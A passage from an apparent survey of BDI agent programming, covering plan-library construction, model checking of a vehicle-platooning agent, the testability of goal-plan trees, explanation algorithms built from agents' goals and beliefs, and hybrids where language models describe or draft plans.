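Experts often know how to do a job without having written it down in a form a program can use. Turning their knowledge into plans is slow, a problem researchers call the knowledge-engineering bottleneck. The work was probably easiest for the shuttle, because astronauts already had written procedures for many faults. It was likely harder for SWARMM, because tactics depend on pilots' judgments about one another. The two and a half years spent on OASIS also covered search algorithms, wind prediction and a user interface. That total indicates a large project, but not how much of the time went into writing plans or whether a conventional program with the same abilities would have taken longer.

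Rao and Georgeff, by contrast, describe an air-combat simulation, apparently SWARMM or a forerunner, in which developers replaced Fortran rules for pilots' reasoning with plans. The time needed to change tactics fell from two months to less than a day. Even if the estimate is rough, this is a big improvement in maintenance, where one might expect a growing library to cause the most trouble.

Rao and Georgeff don't explain how they measured these times, how many changes they counted or how large the changes were. They also say that plans let users enter their own knowledge without mastering a low-level programming language, so part of the saving may have come from no longer waiting for a programmer. Having the Fortran program load its tactics from a readable file at startup might have achieved some of the same benefit. The figure also doesn't show whether the new tactics were correct.

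The boldest claim came from Benfield, Hendrickson and Galanti, who reported in *Making a Strong Business Case for Multiagent Technology* (2006) that BDI technology raised developers' productivity by an average of 350% across a range of complex business applications. If 350% is the increase, a developer did four and a half times as much work in the same period, and a nine-month project would take two months. They worked for Agentis Software, which sold such technology when many potential customers were still waiting for evidence of its costs and benefits.

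This is at least a figure for the cost of development, which advocates of the bottleneck argument seldom provide, and it is some evidence against the view that BDI programs are always expensive to write. But it came from a seller. The developers also used BDI technology inside a larger enterprise architecture, so we can't tell from the average how much of the gain came from beliefs, goals and plans. A business process with documented steps is also more like the procedures in the shuttle's manuals than like air combat. The gain could be real for such processes and much smaller where experts disagree or can't explain what they do.

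None of these figures measures brittleness. To measure it, an evaluator could finish a library, then collect 200 new situations from actual operations and count how often the agent has no applicable plan, chooses a harmful one or keeps repeating a failed attempt. The evaluator would also have to run a conventional program on the same situations. The tests of PRS on shuttle faults came closest, but they used kinds of fault for which the library already had procedures. OASIS's traffic sample tested whether the program could handle a realistic load, but Ljungberg and Lucas don't say how often its advice was wrong.

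The failures described above follow from how the interpreters work, so they can certainly happen. But the reputation of BDI systems for brittleness rests mostly on examples and programmers' experience, which don't establish how often these failures happened in deployed systems. Claims of robustness have the same problem. Ljungberg and Lucas call the design of OASIS inherently robust because one aircraft's agent can fail while the others continue. That is a good reason to expect a software crash to stay contained, but it doesn't protect against a missing plan, because every aircraft agent would lack the same plan.

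### Planning from first principles

An obvious remedy is to let the agent make a new plan when its library has none. A classical planner does this by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. It needs a declarative goal and, for every action, the conditions under which the action works and the effects it has. For the greenhouse, a programmer might write:

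```
use_barrel   needs: rainwater      result: filled(can)
pour(T)      needs: filled(can)    result: moist(T), not filled(can)
```

A planner can work out from these two descriptions that the robot should fill the can and then pour, so nobody has to write the `water` plan. If the programmer adds descriptions of a hose and a sprinkler, the planner can combine them in ways nobody anticipated.

The programmer still has to supply knowledge, now as action descriptions, which can be wrong in the same ways as plans. If the spout is blocked and no description mentions blockages, the planner will recommend filling and pouring again. *Planning in BDI Agents*, a survey by Meneguzzi and De Silva, notes that virtually all BDI interpreters assume a fully observable environment, but the robot may be unable to detect a blockage. Probabilistic planners can allow for hidden faults and uncertain results, though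 the survey describes efforts to combine them with BDI agents as initial work.

Search also takes time. If the robot has 20 possible actions at each step, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten actions. Good planners avoid examining most of them, but an agent may not know in advance how long a difficult problem will take. Relying on search therefore brings back the problem of limited time that BDI agents were meant to solve.

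Developers of critical systems had a further reason to prefer a fixed library. Lucas and Goss recommend ready-made plans to ensure predictable behaviour and good performance. A controller can review such a plan before the agent uses it. With a planner, the controller could review the goal and the action descriptions but might not see the plan until the agent was about to carry it out. Several systems that combined BDI agents with planners also discarded each new plan after using it, so their libraries never improved.

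### Looking ahead through the library

Hierarchical planning keeps the existing plans and searches through ways to combine them. Suppose the barrel holds enough rainwater for one can, the orchids need rainwater, and the tomatoes can have rainwater or tap water. A robot that waters the tomatoes first might use the barrel and leave nothing for the orchids. A hierarchical planner would simulate both choices before the robot moved, detect the conflict, and choose the tap for the tomatoes.

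CANPLAN, which Sardina and Padgham helped to develop, added this kind of look-ahead to a BDI language, and other researchers later made it available for Jason. Such look-ahead fits BDI agents fairly well because both use libraries that break goals into subgoals. In the morning routine, with five subgoals and four plans for each, the planner would consider at most 1,024 combinations of plans, far fewer than the possible sequences of individual actions.

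The programmer has to describe the effects of actions for this method too, since otherwise the planner couldn't predict that using the barrel empties it. The planner also has to predict which conditions will hold later, whereas an ordinary BDI agent can check them when it needs to act. The method only combines plans that are already in the library, so it can't clear the blocked spout unless somebody has written a plan for that. It therefore reduces bad choices between plans but does little about missing ones.

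### Learning which plan to choose

Other researchers tried to correct plan contexts with machine learning, so that the programmer would no longer have to foresee every exception. Each time the agent uses a plan, it records what it believed and whether the plan succeeded. From these records, it learns to predict when the plan will work. After several frosty mornings, the greenhouse robot might learn to avoid the `barrel` plan in frost, and after the heater arrived it could gradually change its prediction.

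Learning needs many attempts, including failed ones. With ten true-or-false conditions and four plans, trying every plan ten times in every situation would take 40,960 trials. The agent can reduce this number by generalising, for example by combining its results from mornings and evenings if the time of day makes no difference. Even so, an agent that gives landing advice can't learn by trying out bad instructions on real aircraft. It can fail safely in a simulator, but the plans that work there may not work with real aircraft.

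The agent must also record success correctly. If the greenhouse robot treated every finished plan as a success, it would learn that `water` works with a blocked spout. Testing whether the soil is moist would fix this case, but a high-level plan can also fail because the agent chose badly at a lower level. If `water` fails because the robot chose the stuck tap, the robot might wrongly learn to avoid `water` instead of `tap`.

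None of these methods became a standard part of BDI programming. In 2020, the most widely used BDI languages still relied on developers to write plans and mostly gave no support for creating new ones while the agent ran. The methods were also hard to compare because researchers had described them in many formal notations. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey from that year, notes that researchers had proposed many variants of the basic BDI model, but nobody had systematically reviewed the architectures for more than a decade.

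Speed was probably another reason projects kept hand-written plan libraries. Xu (2020) points out in *Extending BDI Agents with Robust Program Execution, Adaptive Plan Library* that BDI agents can reason in fast cycles because they expand ready-made plans to suit the situation. A project that needed speed and predictable behaviour could keep both by paying someone to write another plan. Language models later made plans much cheaper to draft, but a drafted plan can still have a context condition that is too broad or undo the work of another plan.

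## Proving and testing what a BDI agent will do

There is little evidence on how often plan libraries have failed in use, so anyone who wants to rely on a BDI agent has to look for its failures beforehand. Fisher, Dennis and Webster write in *Verifying autonomous systems* that methods for certifying machines that decide for themselves are urgently needed. Developers can try to prove that certain failures can't happen, or they can run tests, as programmers do with most software. Proof suits small BDI agents fairly well, but testing is much less promising than their readable plans might suggest.

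### Searching through every run

A model checker starts from a program's initial state and tries everything that could happen next. For the greenhouse robot, the tap may work or fail, and the soil sensor may report a dry tray or a moist one. The checker follows each possibility to a new state and repeats the process, skipping states it has already reached. If the number of states is finite, the search eventually ends. If the checker finds a run that breaks the rule it is checking, it prints that run for the programmer. If it finds none, the rule holds for every run in the search.

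Suppose the rule is that whenever the robot believes a tray is dry, it later believes the tray is moist. The checker could find the run in which the spout is blocked, the `water` plan finishes and the tray is still dry. But someone first has to describe the greenhouse to the checker, and if they assume that pouring always wets the soil, the search will not include this run.

A program model checker runs the program itself, while many other model checkers work on a simplified copy that may differ from the original. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues built a program model checker for BDI agents, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), by extending an existing checker for Java. The agents are usually written in Gwendolen, a BDI language that Dennis and Farwer created for this purpose. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) explains that users write the rules to be checked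 in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". AJPF adds operators for an agent's beliefs, goals and actions.

The method is still current. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) favours BDI agents partly because AJPF checks the agent's operational code in advance, so the checking doesn't slow the agent down. It also suggests translating the logical rules into ordinary language so people without training in logic can judge whether these are the rules they need.

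### A vehicle joins a platoon

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies AJPF to an agent for road vehicles. In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow under automatic control, normally about 5 metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader has another vehicle drop back until there is a gap of about 17 metres, and then grants the request. The joining driver changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then brings the vehicle closer to the one ahead, and automatic steering takes over when they are less than 20 metres apart.

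Conventional controllers handle the speed and steering. A separate program turns their measurements into beliefs, such as that the vehicle has changed lane, and the BDI agent uses these beliefs to choose the next step. Its main plans for joining are:

| What the agent believes | What its plan does |
|---|---|
| The leader hasn't agreed | Ask the leader and wait for agreement |
| The leader has agreed, but the vehicle hasn't changed lane | Set speed and steering to manual, start the lane change and wait for it to finish |
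| The vehicle has changed lane but isn't close enough | Switch to automatic speed control and wait until it is close |
| The vehicle is close enough and its speed control is automatic | Switch to automatic steering |
| All these steps are complete | Tell the leader, wait for confirmation and record that the vehicle has joined |

These plans all serve one goal, which is declarative because it is marked `[achieve]`. A goal marked `[perform]`, such as switching on a controller, is procedural. A reader of a Gwendolen program can tell the two kinds of goal apart by these marks, which isn't possible from the goal alone in AgentSpeak.

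One safety requirement is that a vehicle must not start to change lane until the leader has agreed. In simplified notation, the rule is:

```
ALWAYS  if    GOAL(be in the platoon)
        then  not DO(change lane)  UNLESS  BEL(leader has agreed)
```

A vehicle that has the goal of being in the platoon starts a lane change only after coming to believe that the leader has agreed.

Kamali and colleagues also had to describe the agent's surroundings. They used one small model for the messages the agent might receive and another for the vehicle's responses. Both models deliberately allow any delay, so a message that arrives within three seconds in reality can arrive at any time in the model. A rule that holds for every possible delay therefore also holds for the real ones.

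The verification took around 12 hours, and the rule held. Kamali and colleagues don't give the number of states, but they explain that the search is slow because AJPF tries every combination of beliefs and messages that could reach the agent. For example, eight independent yes-or-no reports would have 256 possible combinations, and three rounds of them would have more than 16 million possible sequences.

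A vehicle that never did anything would obey this rule, so Kamali and colleagues also proved that the agent makes progress. If it asks to join, eventually receives agreement and isn't already in the correct lane, it eventually starts the lane change.

### What the proof guarantees

The proof shows that, for any messages and vehicle responses the two models allow, the agent won't start a lane change unless it believes the leader has agreed. More generally, such a proof can show that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be wrong, meaning forbidden by a written set of rules. It doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true, which depends on the sensors, the messages and the program that turns measurements into beliefs.

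Kamali and colleagues proved that the agent never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. Suppose the sensor reads 18 metres when the real distance is 40. The agent then falsely believes it is close enough and switches on the steering, without breaking the rule. Engineers have to prevent this another way, such as by testing the sensor.

The proof also does not cover the lane change itself, because the driver does it by hand. The driver may turn the wheel too early even if the agent correctly waits for the leader's agreement.

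Kamali and colleagues also checked whether the gap really exists when the leader agrees. This involves too many vehicles for AJPF, so they modelled a leader and three other vehicles by hand and used Uppaal, a checker for systems with clocks. The Uppaal checks took less than three seconds and showed that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. This links one of the agent's beliefs to the physical spacing of the vehicles, but only in a model where vehicles always adjust their spacing in time.

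The verified program also left out two procedures for handling communication delays. One would keep the platoon safe during a recoverable delay, and the other would dissolve the platoon after a worse one. When Kamali and colleagues added these procedures, the search became so large that AJPF couldn't verify any property. The omission is serious because communication problems are an obvious way for a vehicle to end up with outdated beliefs.

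The published formulas call the vehicle's goal `platoon_m`, whereas the printed plans call it `joining` and use `platoon_m` for a belief. Kamali and colleagues print only part of the program and may have changed some names for publication. But if an agent never had a goal with the name used in a rule, the "if" part would never be true and the rule would hold however the agent behaved. Anyone relying on a proof about goals therefore has to check that the goal names in the rule match those in the program.

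### Counting the runs

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, worked out how many tests it would take to cover every run of a BDI agent. They first considered a regular tree of goals and plans with *d* layers of goals. Every goal has *j* applicable plans, and every plan has *k* subgoals, except the plans at the bottom, which contain only actions.

Let *G*(*d*) be the number of ways to achieve a goal with *d* layers, counting its own, and *P*(*d*) the number of ways to carry out a plan whose subgoals have *d* layers. If nothing fails, then

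*P*(0) = 1

*G*(*d*) = *j* × *P*(*d* − 1)

*P*(*d*) = *G*(*d*)*ᵏ*

The agent carries out only one of the *j* plans for a goal, so the number of ways to achieve the goal is the sum of the numbers of ways to carry out each plan. It must achieve all *k* subgoals of that plan, so the number of ways to carry out the plan is the product of the numbers of ways to achieve each subgoal.

With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, *G*(1) is 2 and *P*(1) is 2², or 4. *G*(2) is then 8, *P*(2) is 64 and *G*(3) is 128. With three plans and three subgoals, the same steps give 3, 27, 81, 531,441 and 1,594,323.

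Counting the choices within a single run also gives the total of 128. In each run, the agent pursues seven goals, with one at the top, two below it and four below those. It chooses between two plans for each goal, so there are 2⁷ possible runs. In the larger tree, it pursues 13 goals with three plans each, so there are 3¹³.

### What failure recovery adds

So far we have assumed that every action succeeds. On many BDI platforms, when a plan fails, the interpreter tries the other applicable plans for the same goal. Suppose a goal has two plans, each with a single action. If neither action can fail, there are two possible runs, one for each plan. Allowing failure and recovery raises the total to six. Four of these succeed, because either plan may work at once or after the other has failed. In the remaining two, both plans fail, in one order or the other.

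If each of two plans can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, the goal can succeed in 2*s*(1 + *f*) ways. *f* grows quickly as the tree gets deeper, because a plan can fail at any of its actions and there can be many ways to reach each one. The table gives the number of successful runs for the tree with two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, with one action before, one between and one after the subgoals.

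| Layers of goals | No failures | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

For the larger tree, with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, recovery raises the number of successful runs from about 1.6 million to about 10¹⁰⁷.

Recovery is still worth having. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that if each action in the larger tree has a 5% chance of failing, the agent fails at its main goal 72% of the time without recovery and about 0.8% of the time with it. They assume that actions fail independently and that the interpreter detects each failure, but the greenhouse robot's interpreter didn't detect the blocked spout.

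### Two intentions at once

The count also rises when an agent alternates between intentions. Two sequences of *l* actions can interleave in (2*l*)! / (*l*! × *l*!) ways. In the smaller tree, a run without failures has 13 actions, so two such runs can interleave in 10,400,600 ways. Each intention has 128 such runs, so the total is about 170 billion even if nothing fails.

This figure includes every possible order. An interpreter that takes one step of each intention in turn would produce fewer orders, and some orders may have the same effect, a question Winikoff and Cranefield left for future work. But order does matter in cases like the two dry trays that share a watering can.

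### Are the numbers realistic?

One objection is that most of these runs contain an implausible number of failures. For the larger tree, Winikoff and Cranefield counted only runs in which at most a tenth of the actions fail, and still found about 10⁴⁸ successful runs.

Real agents have less regular goal-plan trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a business workflow at Daimler with 57 goals. It had 294,912 successful runs in which nothing failed. Allowing for failures and recovery raised the number to between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on whether each plan had one action or four. Daimler's developers had ten test scenarios and found it hard to write context conditions that led to the right behaviour in all of them.

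An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops can have at most about 7 billion paths, and most have far fewer. The smaller tree also has 62 actions, but with recovery it has about 6.3 trillion successful runs. Without recovery, it has only 742 runs, including those that fail. Recovery, more than the separation of beliefs, goals and plans, makes this agent hard to test.

### Why readable plans don't make testing easy

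The smaller tree contains only 42 plans. A programmer could read and understand them all in a morning, but would have checked each plan only in isolation. The agent's behavior depends on the order in which it uses the plans and on the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a plan for filling the can may work at the start of the day but fail after another plan has emptied the barrel.

Suppose the programmer adds a third plan for the top goal that uses two subgoals like the existing ones. The new plan is readable, and it may take only a few lines if the plans for its subgoals are already in the library. But by Winikoff and Cranefield's formula, it increases the number of successful runs about nine-million-fold, from about 6 trillion to about 57 quintillion.

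Testers rarely try to cover every run. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, counted the tests needed to meet a weaker standard, which is to take every branch of the program at least once. With recovery, the smaller tree needs 141 tests and the larger one 6,391, both of which are manageable.

These tests can miss failures that depend on history. A test with one dry tray may exercise every branch of the watering plan without revealing the problem with two trays and one can. Winikoff notes that testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum, and that there are reasons to require more testing when a program's behaviour depends on what has happened before. He also compared BDI agents with ordinary programs of the same size that handle errors at a realistic rate. The BDI agents needed more tests in three of his four examples and fewer in the fourth.

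*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* describes faster tests, in which a simulated clock jumps from one event to the next. But even at a million runs a second, the successful runs of the smaller tree would take 73 days, and those of the larger tree could not be finished in any practical time.

### How verifiers reply

Model checking can avoid much of this repetition because it searches states instead of testing each run separately. If the greenhouse robot can fill its can in four ways and ends up with the same beliefs and intentions each time, the checker has to examine what follows only once. Winikoff and Cranefield consider model checking promising for this reason, and because a proof about a subgoal covers every situation in which the agent may pursue it. But they noted in 2014 that model checking worked only for quite small agent systems. The platoon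 fits this assessment, since adding two procedures was enough to make AJPF fail.

Researchers have tried to keep the search small. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) reused an earlier agent with minor changes. Because it checked the parts separately, it did not have to verify the earlier platooning properties again. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) calls slowness the most urgent problem and describes using the AJPF model checker to produce models for other checkers.

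Another approach, taken in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016), is to limit the agent's instructions so that its decisions form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. A checker called PRISM can then calculate how likely an outcome is. The basic result assumes that sensor events and the results of actions are independent of one another, which is doubtful on a foggy road, where several sensors may fail together. A further theorem allows for such connections, but it requires a suitable model of the environment and the human operator.

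Winikoff and Cranefield also consider turning off failure recovery or keeping the tree small, but either would remove much of the reason for using a BDI agent. Their most practical suggestion is to accept some uncertainty and add outside safeguards. Pilots, for example, can't be tested in every situation, so they fly with a co-pilot.

### When part of the agent is learned

A proof about a plan library no longer applies once the agent adds a plan to it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* already listed as future work the problem of guaranteeing that an agent stays within certain bounds whatever new plans it receives or learns. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) chose Gwendolen as the language to extend because it can produce verifiable agents.

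Language models make the problem more pressing because they can draft a new plan for each case. One response, which Nowaczyk recommends, is to have ordinary code decide whether to adopt a model's plans. In his vehicle-fleet example, the model suggests why a vehicle is overheating and proposes reducing its power. Other components compare the proposal with known hazards, check the parameters of each command and run a simulation. The system may then reduce the power, but only within fixed limits and in a way that it can reverse. If a check fails, the system leaves the vehicle alone and alerts a person.

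The platoon proof could be adapted to this design. A verifier could treat the language model as part of the environment and assume that it may propose anything in the permitted format, just as AJPF allows any combination of incoming messages. If the fixed code never issues an irreversible command under that assumption, the result holds whatever the model proposes, and it should still hold if the model is replaced with another. It wouldn't apply to a check that is itself a learned model, unless the proof also allowed that check to give the wrong answer.

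Nowaczyk argues for the design but does not give a proof of this kind about a working agent. Even with such a proof, the model could misdiagnose the fault and propose a harmless command that does nothing about it, or propose several permitted commands that cause trouble together. The verifier could add rules against particular combinations, but somebody would have to think of them, and each rule would need checking against proposals that vary much more than the messages in the platoon.

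## Explanations built from an agent's goals and beliefs

Proofs and tests help people decide whether to use an agent. Once it is running, they may also want to know why it took a particular action. Debrief explained the actions of simulated pilots by rerunning their decisions with parts of the situation removed. BDI agents allow a simpler method because their goals, plans and plan contexts form a tree, and a program can collect the reasons for an action from the branches around it.

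### Why Jo went to the shop

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, explain the method with an example agent called Jo, a visiting academic who wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

| Option | Condition | Steps | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad | Free |
| Ann's office | Ann is there | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee | Good | Free |
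| Shop | Jo has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good | High |

Jo cares most about the quality of the coffee, then about saving money, then about distance. An AgentSpeak program has no entry for such preferences, so Winikoff and colleagues add them to the tree, with notes on the quality, cost and distance of each option. They call such reasons "valuings", a term from Bertram Malle, whose research suggests that people explain their own actions by their beliefs, desires and valuings.

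Suppose Jo has money and a staff card is available, but Ann is out. Jo walks to the shop and pays. If someone asks why Jo paid, the program builds an answer as follows:

1. At the top of the tree, Jo had to choose one of three options. The program notes the condition that made the shop possible (Jo had money) and the one that ruled out the office (Ann was out). The kitchen was still possible, so it also notes that Jo preferred the shop to the kitchen.
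2. It follows the shop branch down to the payment and adds whatever the payment itself required, which is money again. It skips any branch in which Jo had done nothing before paying, since that branch couldn't have affected the payment.
3. It adds the goal that the payment served. It gives this as "get shop coffee" and leaves out "get coffee", because the narrower goal is more informative.
4. It adds any later step that the payment made possible. Here, Jo had to pay in order to get the coffee. Winikoff and colleagues call this kind of reason a link.

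If Ann had left for a meeting just before Jo reached her office, Jo would have gone to the shop after failing to get pod coffee, and the answer would include that failed attempt. A second algorithm turns the collected reasons into English.

### What people preferred

Earlier researchers used shorter explanations. Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, wanted virtual characters in training exercises to explain themselves, because trainees learn more when they understand why the characters act as they do. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) illustrates the two main types of explanation with a boy who opens a window. The explanation can give his belief that someone was outside or his goal of seeing who it was. The program selects the belief or goal from a log of the agent's past states.

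In *Do You Get It?*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010) tested such explanations on an agent that made pancakes. Participants rated how natural each explanation sounded and how useful it would be for learning to make pancakes. The researchers expected the best type of explanation to depend on the action's place in the tree, for example whether it was a step in a fixed sequence or one of several alternatives. Winikoff (2026) reports in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* that the results of these early evaluations did depend partly on the scenario. Harbers and colleagues also found that people rarely preferred links.

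Winikoff and colleagues tested the coffee agent with 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They divided the participants into three groups, told each group that the agent had chosen a different option, and asked everyone to rank five explanations. If the agent had gone to Ann's office, these would be roughly:

| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Preference and belief | This is the best coffee available, and I had no money |
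| General preference | This is the best coffee available |
| Specific preference | This coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's |
| Beliefs only | I had no money, and Ann was in her room |
| Goal and belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in her room |

People ranked the first and third explanations above the others. Two groups, including the one that saw the agent go to the shop, preferred the first to the third. The explanation that gave a general preference ranked last except in the shop group, where "the best coffee available" was a good reason because the shop had the best coffee.

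A second study, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), used an imaginary phone assistant called SAM, which buys its user a bus ticket home although the user normally walks or cycles. Participants, mostly students and contacts on social media, rated five explanations for believability, acceptability and comprehensibility, then ranked them. Their favourite combined beliefs with a preference: no bicycle was available, there was money for the bus, and the bus was the quickest way home, and SAM believed speed mattered most to the user. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for goals. Including a link cut the odds by about two-thirds, but the only explanation with a link was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length.

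In both studies, explanations that combined a goal with beliefs did poorly. This counts against the expectation that readable goals make an agent understandable. Participants wanted to know why the agent chose one option over another, and probably didn't need to hear that Jo wanted coffee. In AgentSpeak, that choice often depends on the order of the plans or on a selection function.

### Asking why the agent didn't do something else

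People who ask for an explanation often want to know why one option was chosen over another. Suppose Jo uses his own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. He also has money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, and Ann is out. Winikoff's algorithm gives six reasons for using his own card. If someone asks why Jo didn't use the colleague's card, it gives only two, that he had his own card and that he preferred to use it. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, these contrastive answers, which address one specific alternative, stayed about the same length once the full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

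Winikoff then showed people three scenarios with a pancake robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario. Winikoff analysed 104 responses, after excluding people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

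Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two pancake scenarios and the full explanation in the third. In the drone scenarios, they preferred the full explanation in the first and had no clear preference in the other two. The contrastive group trusted both systems about half a point more on a five-point scale than the full-explanation group did, but neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who received no explanation.

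In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. These were the same two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation, so asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to predict how it will affect their confidence.

### Popular explanations and true ones

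None of these studies tested whether people could recognise a false explanation. The reason SAM gave for buying the ticket could have scored just as well if the real cause had been a commission from the bus company. Checking whether an explanation is true of the program requires comparing it with a record of what the program did.

In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari connect each reason to an entry in the agent's log. In their example, a household robot orders beer from a shop, and its owner asks why it didn't fetch one from the fridge. Their program compares the contexts of the two plans and finds that the fetching plan requires beer to be in the fridge. It then searches backwards for the last event that made this condition false, and finds that the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge in cycle 8. The owner can look up that entry if the log contains every change in beliefs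 and goals, every plan selection and action, and the text of the plans.

An explanation can give a false reason even when the log is complete. Winikoff's algorithm normally infers preferences from choices, so if an agent could have taken another option and didn't, the algorithm reports a preference for the one it took. The greenhouse robot tried the tap before the barrel only because the `tap` plan came first in the file. The algorithm has a separate label for choices in which the agent takes the first usable option, and it would not report a preference for a choice with that label. But somebody has to label the tree correctly. With the wrong label, the algorithm would falsely report that the robot preferred the tap, and the log would still confirm that both plans were applicable and that the robot chose `tap`.

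Davies and Esfandiari's method avoids this mistake. If someone asked why the robot didn't use the barrel, the search would find no event that had ruled it out, because there was rainwater all along. An empty answer is frustrating, but it at least suggests that the robot's beliefs weren't the reason.

Leaving out true reasons can also mislead people. In the third pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to throwing it in the air. It omitted that the pancake was ready to flip, because this was true of both methods. Anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would not have found out. Winikoff thinks this may be why participants preferred the full explanation, and suggests letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

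The tree may also omit something important. Suppose a free café next to the shop serves excellent coffee, but the shop paid Jo's programmer to leave it out. Jo's explanation could accurately compare the shop with the kitchen and Ann's office without telling the listener why Jo never goes to the café. OASIS's preference for saving fuel would be hard to find for the same reason.

Follow-up questions can help with some of these omissions. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) let a person and an agent gradually reveal what each thinks happened, including the beliefs and plans behind the action. If Jo believed that Ann was out and the questioner had just seen Ann in her office, the dialogue could uncover the disagreement. The log would correctly show what Jo believed, but someone would have to check the office to find out who was right.

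### A language model as narrator

Fixed rules for turning reasons into English produce stiff sentences, such as "I needed to pay shop in order to getCoffee shop". A language model can write more fluently, but it adds a step that may introduce errors. In *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025), Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando present ChatBDI, which adds a chat window to existing Jason programs without changing the agents' source code.

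If a user asks how the household robot would get its owner a beer, ChatBDI retrieves the robot's plans for that goal and has a language model describe them in ordinary language. A person can read the plans and compare them with the description, which makes it easier to check than a language model's account of its own reasoning.

However, these plans come from the library, so the description covers what the robot could do. It might accurately describe both fetching and ordering beer without showing which of these the robot did this morning. To explain a past action, ChatBDI would also need a log like the one Davies and Esfandiari use.

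Gatti and colleagues did not test how accurately the model describes plans, and they acknowledge that this kind of system may distort the agent's intent. For instance, the context of the greenhouse robot's `barrel` plan requires only that there is rainwater, but a model could describe the plan as a backup for when the mains water is off. An operator would probably need to see the plan next to the description to catch the mistake, because the description sounds sensible on its own.

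They did test translation in the other direction, from the user's English into the formal messages that agents exchange. On average, several small models produced the right type of message about 64% of the time and exactly the right content about 25% of the time. The best models reached over 90% for type and 45% for content. Some content errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, which ordinary code could fix.

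Errors in the type of message could be more serious. The models sometimes misclassified a request such as "tell me whether there is beer in the fridge" as a statement. In Jason, a statement sent to an agent normally adds a belief, so the robot might believe there is beer in the fridge because somebody asked about it. A log would record the source of the new belief, and the user could avoid the problem by checking the formal message before ChatBDI sends it.

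### A record for investigators

Courts and investigators need explanations that other people can check. *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a smart building's sensors to estimate how many people were in a room. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, produces an estimate and a confidence level. A Jason agent accepts the estimate if the confidence is high. Otherwise, it applies hand-written rules based on the sensors or declines to answer.

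For each decision, the agent records the plan it used, the time, the forest's confidence and the state of the sensors. With this record and the version of the plan library then in use, an investigator could check whether the agent followed its policy. For example, the investigator could verify that the agent had rejected a low-confidence estimate and chosen the right fallback plan for a missing sensor. The record doesn't show why the forest made its estimate and can't establish whether anyone was in the room. If a suspect had switched off a sensor, the record would show the gap in the data but not its cause.

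Deconto and colleagues tested the agent by removing sensor readings from their data in ten runs. The agent intervened about 216 times per run on average, and about three-quarters of these interventions gave the right answer. This makes the fallback rules useful, though an investigator would need other evidence before relying on any single estimate. One column of the published results is supposed to give the agent's correct answers minus the forest's errors, but none of its ten values matches that subtraction. The first run's value should be 66 (199 minus 133), but the table has 101. This error doesn't affect the three-quarters figure, which comes from other columns, but it makes the claimed advantage over the forest hard to judge.

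## Language models that supply plans and rules to symbolic agents

ChatBDI puts a language model between a person and a Jason agent, but the agent still runs on plans that a programmer wrote. Researchers have also built hybrid agents that use a language model inside a BDI or Soar design. The model may decide whether a hand-written plan fits the situation, write a plan that the library lacks, or write rules for Soar. This could make plan libraries easier to build, but it also introduces a new kind of mistake, because a language model nearly always returns something that looks like an answer.

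### English plans and a learned test of their contexts

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, describe an early hybrid called NatBDI. Its beliefs and plans are English sentences. People write the plans in a fixed format, which for the greenhouse robot might look like this:

```
IF your task is to water the tray
CONSIDERING the soil is dry
  AND you are in the greenhouse
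THEN:
PLAN TO fill the can
pour water on the tray
```

This is AgentSpeak's layout of trigger, context and body. `PLAN TO` marks a subgoal. The agent receives a written description of its surroundings and stores each sentence as a belief.

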